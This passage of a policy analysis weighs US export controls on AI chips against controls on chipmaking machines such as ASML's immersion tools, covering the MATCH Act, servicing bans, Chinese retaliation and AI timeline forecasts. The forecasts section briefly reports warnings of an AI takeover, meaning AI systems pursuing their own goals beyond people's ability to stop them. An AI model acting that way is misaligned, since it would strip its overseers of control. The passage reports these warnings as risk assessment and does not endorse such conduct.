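| 80 | 2.7 million | 1.4 million |
| 92 | 2.3 million | 1.2 million |
| 116 | 1.9 million | 0.9 million |

The American Enterprise Institute concludes that the machines could support "several million" wafers. Its own inputs give about two million, and only if the machines run nonstop. Still, even 1.2 million a year is about 100,000 a month, more than the roughly 60,000 a month forecast for SMIC's entire advanced capacity in 2026.

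The estimate leaves out several factors that would lower it. Makers of memory and older kinds of chips bought some of the 90 machines. Each wafer also has to pass through machines for etching, deposition and measurement, and a shortage of any of these would leave lithography machines idle. But many of the 80 steps don't need an immersion machine, which would raise the ceiling.

The largest omission is memory. According to Epoch AI's figures, Huawei will run out of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) long before it runs out of logic dies in 2026, although the American Enterprise Institute calls logic chips the most consequential of China's bottlenecks, ahead of memory and packaging. The institute puts Huawei's 2026 target at 1.6 million dies. If 143 dies fit on a wafer and half of them work, Huawei needs about 22,000 wafers, or 11 days of SMIC's advanced capacity.

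By the same arithmetic, Huawei's Ascend AI chips need few lithography machines. SemiAnalysis assumed that Ascend dies would use at most 20,000 wafers a month. At 92 to 116 passes per wafer, that is 22 to 28 million passes a year, which 18 to 23 immersion machines could handle if they exposed wafers half the time. China has more than ten times as many. A ban on further machines would therefore have little effect on Ascend production until HBM became plentiful and SMIC needed to expand. It could slow the growth of memory production somewhat sooner, because memory makers such as CXMT also use immersion machines for their finest layers.

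Lithography capacity would become scarcer if SMIC moved to a finer process. For SMIC's 5-nanometre process, the American Enterprise Institute cites the same cost penalty as the Asia Society, 40 to 50 percent over TSMC's equivalent, and a yield as low as 20 percent. If the extra cost is per wafer and the yield is a third of TSMC's, each working die costs more than four times as much. Beijing can pay for that with subsidies, but they can't recover the machine time SMIC spends on dies that fail. At a yield of 20 percent instead of 50, SMIC has to print two and a half times as many wafers for the same number of working dies, and each 5-nanometre wafer probably takes more lithography passes too. The cost estimate dates from March 2025, so SMIC may have improved since.

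### Servicing the machines already in China

Unlike a sales ban, a servicing ban can affect the 300 machines that Chinese fabs already have. It can cover repairs, spare parts, software updates and training (Faisal 2026, *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act*). The American Enterprise Institute reports that immersion machines need specialised maintenance about every six months and that ASML often does this on site in China. American companies are not allowed to service machines in advanced Chinese fabs, but in October 2024 Patel and colleagues found that the Dutch and Japanese governments had not adopted the American restrictions on particular buyers and uses.

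Patel and colleagues considered what would happen if Washington required a licence to sell or service any machine with American content. They thought existing Chinese fabs would be "severely handicapped if not inoperable within six months". Their scenario covers every kind of foreign machine, so a ban on servicing ASML's machines alone would hurt those fabs less.

If such a ban began in June 2027 and machines started to fail six months later, data centres would start receiving fewer chips between August 2028 and February 2029. If a ban on new machines began on the same day, it would have no effect until at least February 2029, even if the fabs had no spare machines.

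A machine that misses its six-month maintenance may keep running but become less accurate. Multi-patterning depends on lining up several exposures very precisely, so SMIC's yield on advanced chips would probably fall before its machines broke down. Fabs can also stockpile parts or take them from other machines. If Beijing gave Huawei priority, it could sacrifice much of the fleet and still keep the 20 or so machines that Ascend production needs. Makers of chips for cars and appliances would then suffer first. Beijing could not shift machines around freely, though, because older models may be too inaccurate for 7-nanometre chips, and moving a lithography machine to another fab without the manufacturer's help is hard.

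A servicing ban could also encourage copying. Critics cited by IO+ warn that Chinese chipmakers could take apart, modify and copy the ASML machines they own. They have less reason to do this while ASML keeps the machines running, because dismantling a machine takes it out of production. But Chinese toolmakers also learn from foreign machines that are working. Patel and colleagues report that fabs often place a Chinese machine next to a Western one and constantly run the same experiments on both to calibrate the Chinese one.

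Unlike a sale, a servicing ban is easy to reverse. If Washington and The Hague lifted it, ASML's engineers could return within weeks, although machines left idle or badly repaired might take longer to get running again. Governments can therefore threaten to stop servicing, or stop it for a time, even after the machines have been sold.

### What the MATCH Act would do

Members of both American parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in both houses of Congress on 2 April 2026. The bill would give the Netherlands, Japan and other allies 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing chipmaking machines in China. According to Stanciuc, if the allies did not, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their machines. It could do this because the machines contain American technology, such as the light sources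 in ASML's machines, which come from Cymer, its subsidiary in California.

Supporters want to pass the bill as part of the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act for 2027. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a move in July to add it and two other export control measures. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval they needed. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he agreed on 3 December, after House and Senate leaders had. *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes Politico calling this a "significant endorsement".

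As of 5 December 2026 the bill was not yet law. In *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*, 葉 (2026) expected the final vote before Congress's year-end recess. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the measures are likely to become law if they stay in the package. If the president signed it in the second half of December and the 150 days began at once, they would end in the second half of May 2027.

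The other two measures cover AI chips. One would ban sales of Nvidia Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the other would require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Congress could therefore tighten chip and equipment controls in a single vote.

The bill originally ended servicing altogether. Faisal reports that negotiators have since softened it to require ASML and others to get American permission to service restricted machines in China. If the Commerce Department refused most requests, the rule would work like a ban. If it allowed routine maintenance, the machines would keep running, but Washington could withdraw permission later, perhaps when AI seemed close to a critical point. A future administration could also trade permission for something else, much as Washington resumed chip sales in 2025 to restart rare earth shipments.

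### Objections from Europe and ASML

The Dutch government objects mainly to the bill's reach beyond American borders. It argues that each country must decide its own export controls, and its foreign ministry called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners", as Stanciuc reports. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise" and planned to raise it with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami in December. The Dutch are willing to work with Washington on chips more generally. Martindale (2026), in *US Secures Netherlands for Pax Silica Alliance in key win*, reported in June that they had joined Pax Silica, a US-led chip alliance, while the dispute over the bill continued.

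Other European governments took the Dutch side at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November. *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), Chinese state news agency Xinhua's summary of a Politico report, lists Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden. Germany has its own interest because two of ASML's main suppliers, Zeiss and Trumpf, are German. After the meeting, the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said "controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed". He offered closer coordination and said Europe's existing controls were effective and had no leakage.

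Šefčovič may be right about leakage, but ASML could sell most of the $13 billion worth of DUV machines legally because the rules did not cover them or allowed licences. His argument for agreement has better support. The EUV ban, which has held longest, was a Dutch decision that followed American lobbying. Agreement on immersion machines took much longer, and Chinese fabs bought machines in the meantime.

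ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that the bill would lead Chinese companies to develop competing machines sooner, which would mean an earlier *S* in the formula above. If *S* came two years earlier, the effect would be two years shorter, but it would disappear only if the Chinese machines arrived before the stockpile ran out. Dassen also has sales to protect. Zhang (2026), in *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*, reports that ASML expects China to provide about 20 percent of its sales in 2026. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, expects new Chinese fabs to support demand in 2027 and beyond.

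Estimates of the cost to ASML vary widely. Pascoe (2026), in *JP Morgan analysts say US law will cut ASML revenue by 10%*, reports that the bank also expects earnings per share to fall about 12 percent below its forecasts. In the bank's worst case, ASML would lose up to half its revenue from servicing existing immersion machines. IO+ gives a range from $1–1.5 billion in lost servicing revenue to $9 billion if ASML lost all its sales to China. The higher figure seems less likely now that negotiators have softened the rules on servicing.

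The bill's sponsors reply that ASML will lose the Chinese market anyway. John Moolenaar, a sponsor who chairs the House committee on China, told *Het Financieele Dagblad* that Beijing would use ASML's machines to build its own industry and eventually push ASML out. Another sponsor, Senator Pete Ricketts, says that keeping advanced machines out of China is necessary to stop it from developing its own chip industry. If Moolenaar is right, the bill would cost ASML only the sales it could have made before Chinese rivals replaced it. Those sales could still be worth a great deal of money, since ASML expects strong demand for years.

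Compulsion could also weaken the controls in the long run. If American law applies to a machine because of its American parts, its maker has a reason to remove them. Patel and colleagues think removing them is practically impossible even in the medium term, since foreign toolmakers depend on American software and components, down to the Windows operating system. Washington can therefore probably compel compliance for now, but over 10 or 15 years it may need allies who want the controls too.

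### Retaliation could come before the controls work

Beijing has prepared legal grounds for retaliation. People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), from Chinese state media, describes regulations that China's State Council issued on 7 April, five days after the MATCH Act's introduction. They allow countermeasures when another country harms China's interests by applying its laws beyond its borders in a way that Beijing regards as a breach of international law. IO+ reports that decrees China adopted in 2026 also threaten heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions.

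ASML could therefore break Chinese rules by obeying American ones, if it had a contract to maintain a fab's machines and Washington refused it permission to send an engineer. IO+ also expects Beijing to further limit exports of critical raw materials, which would hurt American and European manufacturers unconnected to chipmaking machines.

Retaliation of this kind can start within days. In April 2025 Beijing began to require licences for rare earth exports two days after President Trump announced new tariffs. But a ban on new machines from June 2027 would not affect Chinese AI systems before February 2029, after the next American president has taken office. Governments would have to bear the costs for a year and a half or more with no visible benefit, while their own manufacturers asked them to give way. An act of Congress is harder to undo than a Commerce Department rule, but a president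 with the power to permit servicing would still have a simple way to relent.

The strength of Beijing's response would probably depend on how well the controls worked. Patel and colleagues expected a severe one if Washington stopped all sales and servicing, because China's chip production would collapse in the short and medium term. The softened bill leaves Beijing with more to lose by retaliating. As long as ASML is still allowed to repair some machines, penalties that drove it out of China would also damage Chinese fabs. If Washington refused all permission, Beijing would have much less reason to hold back.

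### When Chinese machines could replace ASML's

The date *S* is the least certain number in the calculation. The immersion programme seems to be behind Beijing's 2015 targets but well advanced. The American Enterprise Institute cites a September 2025 report that SMIC was testing its first Chinese-made immersion machine. SMIC was trying to use multi-patterning to make 7-nanometre and possibly 5-nanometre chips on the machine, which was designed for 28-nanometre chips.

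Before fabs can buy a machine that is still under test in quantity, it has to run for thousands of hours without losing accuracy, and its maker has to find suppliers for lenses, light sources and moving stages. The table below therefore uses three hypothetical dates for when Chinese immersion machines become available in quantity. It assumes that a sales ban starts in June 2027, that stockpiled machines last a year, and that the lag for an existing fab is 20 months, the fastest case.

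| Chinese immersion machines in quantity from | China's shortfall grows from | Until | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2029 | February 2030 | September 2030 | 7 months |
| January 2031 | February 2030 | September 2032 | 2 years 7 months |
| January 2033 | February 2030 | September 2034 | 4 years 7 months |

The stockpile matters as much as the Chinese machines. If it lasted three years instead of one, a ban would have no effect in the first case and would affect production for only seven months in the second. The HBM shortage could delay the ban's effect further, because SMIC has no use for more Ascend dies until the shortage eases.

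EUV machines are much harder to build. China's effort is serious, judging by a December 2025 Reuters investigation, cited by the American Enterprise Institute, into what Reuters called China's "Manhattan Project" to rival the West in AI chips. ASML needed 17 years to bring EUV to market, but a Chinese company could take less time because it knows the method works and can study ASML's solutions. People's Daily Online quotes Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, as saying in April that without the machines the MATCH Act covers, China could not make its own chips and probably would not be able to "for years to come". This implies he expects no Chinese substitutes soon, but the quotation gives no date.

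Epoch AI judges that Chinese replacements for the most advanced lithography machines, known as EUV, are unlikely before 2030, which gives a rough lower bound on how long the controls will hold. If a Chinese EUV machine went on sale in January 2031, SMIC would still have to install it, tune a new process and make chips, so the first extra compute would arrive between September 2032 and March 2035. In that case, the EUV ban would have kept China's shortfall growing for about 12 years. If China had a working production machine in 2028, the first extra compute would arrive between late 2029 and early 2032.

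Governments can try to delay *S* by restricting the parts that Chinese toolmakers need. Patel and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that the rules banned EUV machines but not the Zeiss optics inside them, which they consider the most critical component. They counted fewer than 100 critical components, from specific suppliers, that they think governments should restrict. The American Enterprise Institute would leave most component controls to later legislation, because assembling a lithography machine from smuggled parts is much harder than buying a complete one. Waiting makes sense if the aim is to stop smugglers, but a Chinese toolmaker that can buy Zeiss optics today could use them to develop its own machine long before the controls take effect.

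## How AI timelines should set the balance between the two

A new control helps only if the critical date comes after the control takes effect and before it wears off. Anyone with a rough forecast of that date can assume a window of years in which the control works and estimate the probability that the date falls within it.

In this illustration, chip controls work from year 2 to year 8 after a government adopts them, and equipment controls work from year 5 to year 12. The starting years roughly follow Grunewald's lags. The end years are guesses, but it is reasonable to assume that both kinds of control eventually stop working. Wessner (2026) concludes in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* that controls can delay China's progress but cannot secure lasting American leadership.

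If the critical date is equally likely to fall at any point in a range of years, then

chance of helping = years of the range inside the window / all years in the range.

The equipment window covers only the last two of the four years between year 3 and year 7, so a date equally likely to fall anywhere in that range has a 50 percent chance of falling within the window.

| | Date in years 1–3 | Date in years 3–7 | Date in years 7–15 |
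|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls (years 2–8) | 50% | 100% | 12.5% |
| Equipment controls (years 5–12) | 0% | 50% | 62.5% |
| Both (years 2–12) | 50% | 100% | 62.5% |

Few people are sure which range is right. If they give the short, middle and long ranges probabilities *s*, *m* and *l*, which add up to one, the lead of chip controls over equipment controls is

0.5*s* + 0.5*m* − 0.5*l*.

Chip controls therefore come out ahead unless the long range has more than an even chance.

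### How each control props up the other

The figures for chip controls assume that older equipment controls are holding Chinese fabs back. Without those older controls, Chinese chips could replace the missing imports sooner. If chip controls then wore off in year 4, their chances of helping would fall to 50, 25 and 0 percent, and equipment controls would do better in the middle and long ranges. New equipment controls could not prevent this because they have no effect before year 5, so chip controls depend on equipment rules already in force, such as the EUV ban.

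If someone gives the three ranges chances of 40, 40 and 20 percent, chip controls that wear off in year 4 have a 30 percent chance of helping. If older equipment controls make them last until year 8, the chance rises to 62.5 percent. Only the equipment controls still work in years 8 to 12, and including those years raises the chance to 72.5 percent. In this example, equipment controls help mostly by making chip controls last longer.

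Free chip sales weaken equipment controls in turn, as in the earlier example with 16 imported units of compute. If Chinese companies could import as many chips as they wanted, they could make up for any shortfall from their own fabs. Equipment controls would then make China more dependent on foreign chips, as Thompson wants, but would hardly limit its compute.

### Assumptions that change the ranking

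In the middle range, chip controls lead by 100 percent to 50. The two are level if chip controls wear off in year 5 instead of year 8, or if equipment controls start to work in year 3, which is realistic for a ban on servicing or on machines for existing fabs. For a date in years 3 to 7, the kind of equipment control therefore matters as much as the choice between chips and equipment.

In the long range, equipment controls do better than chip controls only because they last longer. If equipment controls wore off in year 8, as chip controls do, both would have a 12.5 percent chance.

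The table also treats a control as either working or not, although an equipment control takes effect gradually. Suppose its effect grows steadily from nothing in year 5 to full strength in year 8. For a date in years 3 to 7, the expected effect falls from 50 percent of full strength to about 17 percent. For a date in years 7 to 15, it is almost unchanged at 60 percent. Slow growth weakens the case for new equipment controls mainly in the middle range.

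Smuggling weakens chip controls. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis article, that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. If an H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is enough for roughly 1.1 million H100s, more than a third of ChinaTalk's estimate for the whole country. Even a perfectly timed chip control has only half the effect if it stops only half the chips it covers.

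### Forecasts at the end of 2026

Forecasts of the critical date now matter much more in the policy debate. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, treats recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, as central to the American argument over technology controls.

The starkest recent warning came from Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training AI models on human feedback and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. He opened a lecture series in Toronto on 9 November by saying he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", as Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless*. He defined a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals and people no longer being able to stop them. Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer after whom the lectures are named, said at the same event that superintelligence was closer than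 expected, according to Field (2026) in *'Sock puppets'*.

A week later, Christiano told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the chance of superintelligence within a year was about one in three if developers do not slow down, and that the risk of a takeover in that time was nearer to 10 percent than to 1. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarises Christiano's view as a 50 percent chance of disaster if developers press ahead as fast as they can. These are estimates of danger more than of the critical date. But a country's share of compute would matter most before a takeover, so his critical date is presumably earlier still.

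The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects a similar pace. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted on 10 November that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They mean an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Their methods put its arrival between February 2027 and mid-2028. They also see a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

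Their main new evidence was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to AI. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. If AI's share were still 80 percent at 1.4 times, AI alone would make progress about 1.3 times as fast.

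In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) first endorsed METR's findings and then became more doubtful. METR measured progress in AI research, and he notes that AI might automate that research without soon becoming superhuman at everything else, because it lacks data from other fields. He also thinks Anthropic may have sped up partly by giving its researchers more chips for experiments. According to a model he cites, experimental compute at twice its usual trend would by itself make progress 1.24 times as fast.

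He also questions how much AI helps each researcher. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported working up to 12 times faster. But when OpenAI asked its own researchers what they would give up to keep the latest AI instead of an older model, the median answer was 30 percent of their team's compute or 40 percent of its staff. Tadepalli calculates that these answers imply researchers work only about 1.3 times faster and overall progress is 10 to 12 percent faster. He expects the true effect to be only a little larger.

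His doubts weaken one part of the case for chip controls by making a critical date in 2027 less likely, but they could strengthen the other. If extra experiments explain much of Anthropic's speed-up, research depends even more on chips than the forecasters assumed, and a country without chips would fall further behind each year.

Most of the less urgent forecasts that give dates are older. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cited independent experts whose median dates for automated AI research ranged from 2028 to 2033. The International Center for Law & Economics quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who in February 2025 added a few years to company leaders' predictions and arrived at 2030 or slightly later.

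The recent record of AI forecasts gives some reason to prefer the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Forecasters with the best record in geopolitics underestimated progress the most, and AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since what they expected in six months took six to 18. If the same ratio held for longer forecasts, "within a year" would mean one to three years, which is the short range in the table. But 18 months of fairly near-term predictions are weak evidence about superintelligence.

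The forecasts also change quickly. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported only slightly earlier dates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Even under their fastest model at that point, the speed-up they now infer for November had less than a 4 percent chance. Governments cannot adjust equipment controls to match forecasts that change this much in three months, because each adjustment takes years to have an effect.

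### If the critical date is 2027

Under the illustrative windows, a chip control adopted in January 2027 would work from 2029 to 2035 and an equipment control from 2032 to 2039. If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, and the superhuman AI researcher marks the critical date, both controls would come too late. Manheim's objection to new equipment controls would then also apply to new chip controls.

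Controls that began years ago would still matter, as would measures that act on existing chips, such as the November rule on remote access. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) cites a CNBC report that tighter restrictions on access to Nvidia chips, together with limits on distillation, could widen the gap between American and Chinese models through 2027. If Beijing let in the H200s waiting in Hong Kong, that could affect the gap just as quickly.

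New controls could still help even if there is a serious chance of an early date, because the date may also come later. Suppose someone accepts Christiano's one-in-three chance that the date falls in the coming year, gives another third to years 1 to 3, and splits the rest equally between the middle and long ranges. A new chip control would then have a 35 percent chance of helping, and a new equipment control would have a 19 percent chance.

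### Self-improvement or widespread use

More than one date may also matter. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates three claims that people often treat as one: that AI will soon automate AI research, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world very soon afterwards. Someone can accept the first and doubt the other two.

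Whether the concern is AI self-improvement or widespread use affects which control looks better. Self-improvement depends on the chips that a few companies use for research and training, while widespread use depends on how many copies of a model a whole country can run for years. If self-improvement began in mid-2029 and the economic and military effects peaked in 2036, a chip control adopted in January 2027 would cover the first date, and an equipment control adopted at the same time would cover the second.

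The International Center for Law & Economics quotes Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis as saying that training a model does almost nothing by itself, and that economic growth and military power come from running it at scale. People who expect self-improvement to produce a lasting lead would reply that the later date hardly matters, because the outcome will already have been settled at the earlier one.

Theft could make running AI models more important than training them. Christiano fears that China could steal a superintelligent model from an American company with weak security, so he wants companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect them. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the method for training a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the model itself. After such a theft, years of restricting China's training runs would have gained the United States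 little. China would still need chips to run the stolen model, so Huawei's Ascend chips would become more important, as would the controls on memory and chipmaking machines that limit their supply.

AI could also speed up chipmaking. Suppose that from year 3 it halves the time remaining to build fabs, tune processes and develop Chinese substitutes. The equipment window would then run from year 4 to year 7.5, and the chip window from year 2 to year 5.5. For a date between years 3 and 7, equipment controls would have a 75 percent chance of helping and chip controls 62.5 percent, so the ranking would reverse.

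AI will probably speed up some steps more than others. It can help engineers design a machine or find the cause of a low yield, but concrete still has to set and wafers still spend months in the fab. If AI sped up only the development of substitutes, equipment controls would still start in year 5 and their chance would stay at 50 percent, so chip controls would remain ahead.

### Political cost and room to change course

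A control hurts a government politically before it brings any benefit. Under the illustrative windows, the benefit takes two years to arrive for chip controls and five for equipment controls.

The long lag also has a political advantage, because an equipment control continues to have an effect after it is repealed. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance each year that a government lifts a control. If the critical date falls in year 7, a chip control has to last about five years, since chips sold later would arrive too late to make much difference. The chance of that is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent. An equipment control has to last only two years, which has an 81 percent chance, although lifting it then would reduce its effect.

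The International Center for Law & Economics recommends that governments state the forecasts behind their controls, choose measures for checking them and adjust the rules as evidence comes in. This approach suits chip controls better than equipment controls. A government that waits three years before restricting chips can still limit China's compute in year 5 or 6. If it waits three years to restrict a machine, Chinese fabs can stock up in the meantime. The wait probably won't delay the Chinese replacement, so the control permanently loses three years of effect.

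Someone who is fairly confident about when powerful AI will arrive can use the less useful control as insurance against a wrong forecast. A person who expects it in 2028 should still want to keep existing equipment controls, and someone who expects it in 2038 has a similar reason to restrict chips. But restricting chips as insurance may have a larger downside, since it could help Huawei during the ten years before chip denial matters.

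### A draft treaty that is stricter on machines

Controls could also affect whether the two countries can agree to limit AI, and how easily they could check each other's compliance. The proposal by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute includes a full draft treaty. The treaty would bar members from developing superintelligence or training any model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a third of what DeepSeek used for V3. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be kept at a declared site under continuous monitoring.

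The draft treaty is much stricter about machines for making AI chips than about the chips themselves. Members could normally sell each other AI chips, because approval would be the default and inspectors would track every shipment. Transfers of machines would not be approved by default. Each would need the consent of the treaty's executive council, which at first would consist of the United States and China. The council would consider whether the receiving country might divert the machine or leave the treaty. Countries outside the treaty would normally get neither chips nor machines.

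Scher and colleagues explain that AI chips typically last a few years, while a factory can make new ones for many years. They worry most about a country that joins, builds a chip industry with other members' help and then leaves. For the same reason, the council could limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, allowing enough to replace old ones and expand modestly. A country that already has chips could try to build superintelligence soon after leaving, whereas one with neither chips nor the means to make them might need a decade or more, which would give the others time to respond.

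The rule on machines applies within countries as well as between them. If Applied Materials wanted to sell Intel a machine to make AI chips in Arizona, Beijing could block the sale. The draft lets members trade freely in machines for other advanced chips, but many machines can make both kinds. Negotiators would have to decide how to treat those machines in an annex that has not yet been written.

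The treaty would allow trade in chips because inspectors would know where each one was and what it was doing. Without inspections, the same reasoning supports restricting both chips and chipmaking machines, so it does not justify selling China unmonitored chips today. The proposal acknowledges that neither government is yet willing to sign.

Marsh, in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post for the AI Futures Project, also leans toward equipment controls, but without assuming a treaty. He thinks chip controls are probably useful if timelines are short and the United States races China without an agreement. But they encourage smuggling, and hidden chips would make a later agreement harder to verify. He finds equipment controls "somewhat more promising", especially if the United States also allows sales of chips whose location can be verified. That combination would keep Chinese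 production small and make imported chips easier to count. He has low confidence in this view, partly because equipment controls might help Chinese toolmakers in the long run.

Marsh is also unsure whether a larger American lead would make a deal more likely, the point on which Wildeford and alesziegler disagree. He thinks it depends on which side wants a deal more. Stricter controls could help if Washington already wants a deal and Beijing is hesitating, but if Beijing is keener, they could leave Washington with too little reason to sign.

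### Recommendations for each timeline

The table shows what each position should recommend if its supporters accept the illustrative windows. The years run from the adoption of a new control.

| Position | Date in years 1–3 | Date in years 3–7 | Date in years 7–15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny finished chips | Block sales and rental now | Block chips and keep the older equipment controls | Put most effort into equipment controls |
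| Sell chips, withhold machines | Postpone chip sales | Rent chips out, or sell weaker ones, and stop about two years before the date | Sell chips and tighten equipment controls |
| Controls come too late or wear off | Add no slow equipment controls | Accept chip controls | Oppose equipment controls only if they will wear off by year 7 |
| Seek an agreement first | Start talks and locate existing chips | Sell only monitored chips, and withhold machines | Also agree limits on chip production |

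The case for denying China chips is strongest if the date is near. If the date falls after year 7, chip controls have only a 12.5 percent chance of helping. Amodei and Wildeford could accept this without contradicting themselves, because both expect the important years to come sooner. Smith wants to preserve an American lead for five or ten years whatever happens with AI, so he needs both chip and equipment controls.

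Thompson's plan fits the long range best. Chips sold in 2027 would be obsolete by 2038, while machines withheld now could still limit Chinese production then. If the date falls in years 1 to 3, the plan would give China more compute when it mattered most. Thompson could still defend it by arguing that a sudden American advantage might lead China to attack Taiwan. He would then be accepting a stronger Chinese AI industry to reduce the risk of war, and the window calculation cannot show whether that is worthwhile.

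If the date is near, the argument that controls come too late is strongest against new equipment controls that take effect slowly. It does not justify removing old ones, which are already working. Looser rules on chips and memory are the riskiest part of Triolo's proposal only if the date is near. If it is more than seven years away, looser rules on chipmaking machines are riskier, because machines sold in 2027 would still be making chips in the late 2030s.
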